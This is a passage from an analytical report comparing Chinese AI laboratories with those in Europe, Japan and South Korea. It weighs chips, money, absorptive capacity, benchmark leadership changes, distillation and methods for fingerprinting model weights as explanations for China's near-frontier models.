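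On 18 August the government eliminated Motif anyway. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, a Korean benchmark for 15, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Motif came last with both the experts and the users. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling. They point out that the users knew which company had made each model, and that the experts graded vague qualities such as "future plans". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), the deputy minister in charge blamed a relatively low usability score. Since a quarter of the marks depended on the index, every contestant had a reason to train for its tests, and Motif may have done so most successfully. Its score of 47 on the index is good evidence of skill, but may overstate how well the model works in practice.

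South Korea has a lot of AI laboratories for a country of 52 million people. Artificial Analysis ranks it third in AI, behind the United States and China, largely because it has so many competitive developers. The developers it mentions include Trillion Labs and the telephone company KT. South Korea differs from China less in the number of its laboratories than in how far behind they are.

### Japan

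Japanese companies have mostly aimed at specialized or local uses rather than the general frontier. Axios lists PLaMo, which Preferred Networks adapts for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and Rakuten's model, which is mainly for Japanese speakers. Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos, but Fugu Ultra directs work to American companies' models, so its performance comes largely from them.

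Others have adapted Chinese weights. In January 2025, days after R1's release, the internet company CyberAgent published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese. CyberAgent made it by further training, in Japanese, a model that DeepSeek had built from one of Alibaba's. This is a sensible way to get a good Japanese model cheaply. But CyberAgent did none of the original pre-training, so its model is not evidence that Japan could have produced the base model.

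### Testing the open route

In an earlier worked example, a shared route open to everyone gave any laboratory a 0.8 chance of reaching near-frontier level. Mistral and the four Korean companies in the table are five serious attempts at a general model. The probability that at most one of them would succeed is 0.7 per cent if each had a 0.8 chance, and 74 per cent if each had a 0.2 chance.

The first figure rises to 6 per cent if Motif counts as a second success, which is defensible given how close it was to GLM-5.2 in August. The calculation also treats the five attempts as independent, although the Korean companies shared data and a sponsor. Even so, a route that works for nearly anyone seems unlikely. The Chinese laboratories that succeeded must have had something else, and the failures of Baichuan and 01.AI within China also suggest this.

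### What China has more of

The table compares China, Europe and South Korea. Where it gives one company's figures, they are examples and not national totals.

| Input | China | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.4 billion | 450 million (EU) | 52 million |
| Private money | 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion (DeepSeek, 2026) | €1.7 billion (Mistral, 2025) | $17 million (Motif, total to 2026) |
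| State money | 4.9% of Zhipu's shares (2026) | €20 billion planned for AI data centres (EU, 2025) | About $350 million for the model contest (from 2025) |
| Chips for one developer | 2,048 Nvidia H800 (DeepSeek-V3, 2024) | 3,800 Nvidia chips (Mistral Large 4, 2026) | 768 Nvidia B200 (Motif, 2026) |
| Model developers with large cloud businesses | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | None of similar size | Naver, on a smaller scale |
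| Leading American models officially on sale | No | Yes | Yes |

The table omits researcher numbers because national counts depend so much on who qualifies as a researcher. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and found that 28 per cent of the top fifth worked in China and 42 per cent in the United States. The remaining 30 per cent worked everywhere else, including Europe, Japan and South Korea. A large pool can supply many laboratories, since each needs only a few hundred people and Motif managed with fewer than 30. South Korea can therefore staff several teams too, but China can lose dozens of good researchers to failed start-ups and still have enough.

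**Chips** matter differently for one model than for a series of them. Motif's 768 B200s have about the raw speed of 1,700 H800s, not far below what DeepSeek used for V3. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million, which any of these countries can afford. A frontier model costs far more. *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026) reports an estimate by South Korea's science minister that a model in the class of Claude Mythos would need about 10,000 of the latest chips. The chips alone would cost 3.5 trillion won, about seven times the budget of the whole contest.

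The South Korean government is giving each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 chips and 40 billion won. Even if it gave all the chips to one team, that team would have less than a third of the minister's figure. Dividing a small supply keeps more laboratories running but makes it harder for any of them to reach the frontier. Officials are now considering a project led by a single company. A country can have many near-frontier laboratories only if it has several times as many chips as one of them needs. SK Group, Naver and others plan to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029. This could completely change South Korea's position, although Kan and colleagues expect the companies to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

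China's laboratories are also short of chips. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-class chips to use. But for a long time the Chinese laboratories had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. That advantage is shrinking. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity.

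China's large technology companies may be its clearest difference from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Each has profits from another business, computing for its own use and a reason not to depend on a competitor's model. Each can decide separately to build a model, so no single investor or ministry has to approve them all. They can also rent chips to start-ups. The group now extends well beyond cloud companies. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors, and that the model matched American releases from February.

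**A large home market without American rivals** leaves room for more than one supplier. A company in Paris or Seoul that wants a general assistant can buy Claude or Gemini, so a local developer has to offer something else, such as better Korean or control over the data. In China, developers officially compete only with one another. But sales at home can't have paid for the Chinese laboratories' rise. Zhipu had revenue of $106 million in 2025, Gordon notes, but investors at times valued it at over $127 billion the following summer. The protected market probably matters mainly because it leads investors to expect profits later.

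The United States also has several frontier developers, and its companies compete with one another without any protection. Like China, it has scale, with many researchers, a huge home market and several technology companies that have cloud platforms and money to spare. These features seem more important than the absence of foreign rivals, which may matter only for countries that would otherwise buy from abroad.

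### Absorptive capacity

To benefit from other people's work, a laboratory needs what economists call absorptive capacity. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined this as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Doing research therefore produces new results and also makes the firm better at using other people's results.

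In simplified form, their model says that a firm's useful knowledge is

K = M + γE

where M comes from its own research, E is the knowledge available outside, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of E that the firm can use. The important assumption is that γ grows with M. Suppose two laboratories can read the same papers, worth 100 units. The first has 10 units of its own and can use a fifth of the papers, so it ends with 30. The second has 20 of its own and can use half, so it ends with 70.

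The second laboratory got 50 of its 70 units from outside, so if we count where its ideas began, it mostly borrowed. But both laboratories had the same papers to borrow from, so the whole difference between them comes from their own research. The dispute about the Chinese laboratories is similar. It can be true both that most of the ideas in GLM-5 began elsewhere and that Zhipu's own skill is why it has a strong model when others with the same papers don't.

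Events inside the laboratories fit the theory. When Zhipu first tried DeepSeek's latent attention, its model got worse, and Zhipu had to run its own experiments to recover most of the lost performance. A team without experience of large training runs might have concluded that the design didn't work. Using a teacher model's answers well also takes experience.

Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm which neglects a fast-moving field early on may later fail to see what it is missing. A company that only adapts other people's weights runs this risk, since it never learns why a pre-training run fails. This could hurt some Japanese developers, but it doesn't explain South Korea. LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all pre-trained language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet Motif, a far younger company, beat LG and SK Telecom on the index. Motif's parent makes software for running AI on large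 numbers of chips, so the parent's engineers may have brought the knowledge that mattered.

Explaining a laboratory's success by its absorptive capacity is circular if that capacity is inferred from the success. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the capacity beforehand, for example by counting how many large models a team's members had already trained, and then see whether it predicts which laboratories benefit most from the next published design.

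### Terms of service, ambition and money

European, Japanese and Korean companies may have used American models less than they could have. A company that sells to American customers, or could easily be sued in the United States, has more to lose by distilling American models in violation of the developers' terms. SK Telecom even bought shares in Anthropic in 2023. If such companies mostly obeyed the terms, they had access to Claude but did little to distill it.

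DeepSeek's designs were free for everyone to use, yet Europe, Japan and South Korea have few such laboratories. This is fairly strong evidence that open diffusion is not enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence against shared extraction, because laboratories there may hardly have tried it, and nobody has published counts of distillation by Mistral or the Korean companies. Companies outside China had a lawful substitute, since DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train other models on R1's answers. But those answers were less useful for training than Claude's, especially for the long programming tasks on which Chinese models now do well.

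Many developers outside China also never aimed for the top of the general rankings. Mistral advertises control over the model and data as much as performance, and PLaMo's customers need a system that handles Japanese business documents. A weak score on an index of mainly English tasks is little evidence of whether such a company could have built a better model. This applies less to LG, which said it wanted to equal or beat models of the same size worldwide.

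The third difference is money, though the evidence on its importance is mixed. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at the start, yet its first model, Inkling, scored 42 points to Motif's 47. Lambert adds that the Chinese laboratories have raised orders of magnitude less than the American industry. He suggests that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, which would help followers in Seoul as much as in Beijing. A laboratory can therefore build a good model without billions, but a lack of money may well stop it from going further once a competitive model needs ten thousand chips. *K EXAONE Technical Report*, LG's account of its earlier model K-EXAONE, mentions South Korea's shortage of AI data centres and chips.

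China differs from the other countries in nearly all these respects at once, and there are too few countries for any statistical method to separate the effects. Following one team through a change in its circumstances would be more informative. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave South Korea to find the money and chips it needs. If the same few dozen engineers then built a near-frontier model somewhere with more of both, that would be strong evidence that they already had the skill in Seoul.

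## Changes of leader as a test for a single hidden source

A laboratory that had secretly obtained an American company's weights would have a frontier model while its Chinese rivals were still building theirs, and it should lead them until they caught up with the stolen model. The best Chinese models were around five months behind the frontier in the summer of 2026, so a single theft would have given a lead of roughly that length, and a thief with continuing access could have stayed ahead indefinitely. The thief's model would also have the same number of layers as the original and much the same weights.

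If all the laboratories shared one secret, they should improve at the same time, and their ranking should change little. Laboratories that work independently should overtake one another and be good at different things.

### Who led from January 2025

The table shows which Chinese model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It covers open-weight models and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, which customers can only use through Alibaba. The index changed several times, so scores can be compared only within a row.

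| From | Laboratory | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 60, against an estimated 58 for Kimi k1.5 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 62, against 60 for R1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 68, against 62 for Qwen3 |
| November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 67, against 61 for MiniMax-M2 |
| February 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Ahead of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus |
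| April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 54, against 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max | 56.6, against 54 for Kimi K2.6 |
| June 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 51, with Qwen3.7 Max below that |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57, against 51 for GLM-5.2 |
| By September 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 45, against 44 for Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46, against 45 for GLM-5.3 |
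| October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55, against 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro |

The lead changed eleven times in 21 months, and five companies held it. MiniMax is the only one of the five main laboratories missing from the table, although M2 may have led the open models for a week or two before Kimi K2 Thinking came out.

In early 2025 the lead passed between DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025). DeepSeek then published less. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* (2025) still ranked DeepSeek first that summer, by output rather than ability, but suggested that publishing less had let others close the gap. By November DeepSeek's latest model had 57 points, ten fewer than Moonshot's, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). The table may miss a change of leader or two in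 between, because Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all released new flagship models that summer.

The lead changed more often in 2026. GLM-5 took it on 11 February, when Artificial Analysis published *GLM-5*, and lost it on 20 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Ten days later Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro was level with Kimi K2.6. Between GLM-5's release and Kimi K3's on 16 July, four models led for an average of 39 days each, and none led for close to five months.

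Some of the changes of leader are doubtful. GLM-5.2 took the lead in the month when Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.1 of its index, which lowered Qwen3.7 Max's score. Epoch AI's index puts Qwen3.7 Max slightly ahead of GLM-5.2, at 153.2 to 152.7, but the margins of error are many times larger than the difference. GLM-5.3's one-point lead over Kimi K3 comes from a comparison that Xiaomi published, and it also follows a revision of the index. Without GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.7 Max (whose weights are private), the lead still changed seven times.

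Moonshot's current lead is the largest. Artificial Analysis gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on version 5.0 and the next open-weight model, DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash, 33. If any laboratory has an exclusive source, it is most likely Moonshot. But the lead was only weeks old in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists Tencent's Hy4 alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top of a newer index.

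### How much of the order survived four months

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of laboratories, one checks whether the same laboratory was ahead both times. If C pairs kept their order, D pairs reversed it, and there are n laboratories, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Random rankings give 0 on average.

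Version 4.0 of the index was in use in both February and June 2026. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) reports that Zhipu was first in February, Moonshot second and Alibaba third, so MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were lower. On 7 June the order was Alibaba (56.6), MiniMax (54.7), Moonshot (54), Xiaomi (53.8), DeepSeek (51.5) and Zhipu. The June positions come from MEO Advisors' list, except Moonshot's, which is based on its April score.

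Six laboratories make 15 pairs. Zhipu fell from first to last, which reversed all five of its pairs. Alibaba and MiniMax both overtook Moonshot, so D is at least 7. Moonshot stayed ahead of Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and Alibaba stayed ahead of MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, so C is at least 5. The other three pairs are those among MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, whose order in February is uncertain. If all three reversed,

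τ = (5 − 10) / 15 = −0.33

and if none did,

τ = (8 − 7) / 15 = 0.07

With six laboratories, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so either value could easily arise by chance. The February ranking did not predict the June one, whereas a laboratory with a lasting private advantage should have kept its place.

Only 0.2 points separated Moonshot from Xiaomi in June, so small differences affect the ranking. Zhipu was last, but it released GLM-5.2 later that month and was first again.

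### Why the newest model usually leads

Zhipu's return shows the main weakness of the test. Suppose five equally good laboratories release models in random order, and every new model beats all the earlier ones. The lead then changes unless the same laboratory releases twice in a row, so four releases in five produce a new leader. This is true whether the laboratories improved through their own research, published designs or training on Claude's answers.

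The changes of leader therefore count against the few-beneficiaries explanation, but they barely help distinguish broad capacity from shared extraction or open diffusion. The lead also changes among American companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tied at 57 on 20 April 2026. OpenAI was ahead ten days later, Anthropic in June and Google at the end of October.

Theft by one laboratory is also still possible. A stolen method for one stage of training might save a laboratory money without putting it in the lead, and a single stolen model loses its value as better models are released. The table only makes it unlikely that one laboratory had a large, lasting advantage.

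The laboratories' strengths differ on some tests, as independent work predicts, but not on others. In April the best models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all scored between 34 and 36 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and between 43 and 46 per cent on a test of command-line work. They differed much more on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot 6, Xiaomi 4 and DeepSeek −10. The similar command-line scores would fit a shared teacher model or shared practice tasks, but three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

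### Gains after American releases

If the laboratories' capability comes from shared extraction, several of them should improve some weeks after a strong new American model goes on sale, especially at whatever that model does unusually well. Broad capacity doesn't predict this pattern. The laboratories would need those weeks to collect the model's answers, clean them and train on them.

Several Chinese models came out close to new American ones. GLM-5 was released in the same few weeks as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and GLM-5.2 within two weeks of Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out in the same eight days as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5. But a laboratory can hardly have built its new flagship on answers from a model that had been on sale for a few days.

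Competition for attention explains the timing better. Recode China AI writes that Chinese laboratories hurried to release models before the New Year holiday in February because they had heard that DeepSeek-V4 was coming. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 appeared just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. American companies also release models so often that almost any Chinese release follows one by a few weeks. They released at least six important models between June and September 2026.

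Updates that mostly change the post-training, where a teacher's answers help most, are more useful for this test. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an early case, gained 8 points over the original R1 with the same architecture and came out six weeks after OpenAI's o3. That delay is about right for training on o3's answers, but four months of DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning could have produced the same gain.

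October 2026 provides the strongest case for shared extraction. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash 44 days later, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after that. Anonymous sources told The Information that these two models relied heavily on Astra's answers.

kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an article on a Belarusian technology site, reports that Moonshot's new model scores 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on the index. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' office work in pairs, its rating rose by 312 Elo points, enough to beat Kimi K3 in about 86 per cent of comparisons. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, its score rose from 13 to 65.7 per cent, above Astra's 58.2. A model that only imitated Astra would be unlikely to beat it, so Moonshot must have added something, probably a good deal of reinforcement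 learning. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot attributes the gains to using much more computing power in post-training.

On Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 per cent. Moonshot attributes the rise to security material in its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks, and removed that material for the version whose weights it planned to publish. That version still solved 81.0 per cent, keeping more than four-fifths of the gain, so most of the improvement probably came from better programming in general. Either a teacher model's answers or more practice could have made it better at programming.

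The October releases match what shared extraction predicts, but they are one episode involving two laboratories. A fair test would compare laboratories that used Astra's answers with others that updated their models in the same weeks without using them. Xiaomi and Zhipu might have served as the comparison, but Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro too early, and Zhipu did not release GLM-5.4 until late November.

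### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. American prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. They charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, and later expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

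The files described the computing systems on which Google trains its models, including its own TPU chips, its servers and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They were not model weights. The companies that stood to benefit were Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he had founded. He told investors that Zhisuan could build a computing platform like Google's.

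Neither company is one of the five laboratories, and neither produced a near-frontier model. The case shows that one employee could take valuable secrets from a leading American company for months, which makes theft more plausible in general. It doesn't link any of the five to stolen material.

Model weights have also leaked, though less dramatically. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The 2026 accusations against the Chinese laboratories concern distillation, not copied weights. This is only weak evidence that no weights were stolen, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it.

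### Fingerprints in the weights

If a laboratory had built its model from stolen weights, a comparison with the original could probably reveal it. Further training changes a model's behaviour a great deal but usually leaves the broad pattern of its weights in place. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure the overall size of each weight matrix W as

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all its entries)

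They do this for the same kind of matrix in every layer, such as the attention query matrix, to get a profile of the model from its first layer to its last. They then correlate two models' profiles and average the correlation over seven kinds of matrix. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its profile to match the other's length.

Suppose a model has three layers with sizes 10, 12 and 15. After further training, the sizes might be 10.1, 12.0 and 15.1, and their correlation with the original sizes would be almost exactly 1. For an unrelated model with sizes 14, 11 and 13, the correlation with the original sizes would be about −0.2.

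Chen and colleagues tested their methods on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. Models built on the same base scored close to 1, for example 0.997 for Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-trained version. Pairs across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series, which differ in design and pre-training data, averaged 0.48, and unrelated models scored lower. A second measure compares the directions in the matrices instead of their size, and roughly indicates how much training followed the split. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data for a Llama model tenfold. Their detailed results cover models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the methods might work less well on a model with trillions.

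The comparison needs both sets of weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so outsiders can't check whether one descends from the other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can run the check privately, and a thief would have to expect that. All but one of the models in the table have public weights. This is mild evidence that the weights weren't stolen, because publishing stolen weights would give the victim the best possible evidence of the theft. An independent auditor with access to the American companies' weights could settle the question much more firmly.

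Outsiders can at least compare the Chinese models with one another. If several laboratories had started from the same stolen model, their models' weights should match. The models' designs already make a shared starting point unlikely. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 40. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* shows that GLM-5.4 has 78 and runs 28 of them twice.

Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In 2025, critics accused Huawei of building one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen without saying so, which Huawei denied. The critics compared how the spread of each model's weights varied from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927. When Chen and colleagues tested a method of this kind, pairs of models that shared a base scored 0.999 or more, but at scores around 0.92 the method could not reliably tell unrelated models from models in the same series. The Pangu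 figure was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

Other methods need only a model's predictions. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives two models the same 250 prompts and compares the 20 tokens that each considers most likely to come next. The score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two, so lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Models with a shared base averaged 0.39 and unrelated models 0.22, but models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. A high score can therefore mean shared training text rather than copied weights.

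None of these methods would reliably expose distillation, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. Wu and colleagues tested five small models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Their method ranked the correct starting model first or second every time. Only one model's closest match was another that had learned from R1.
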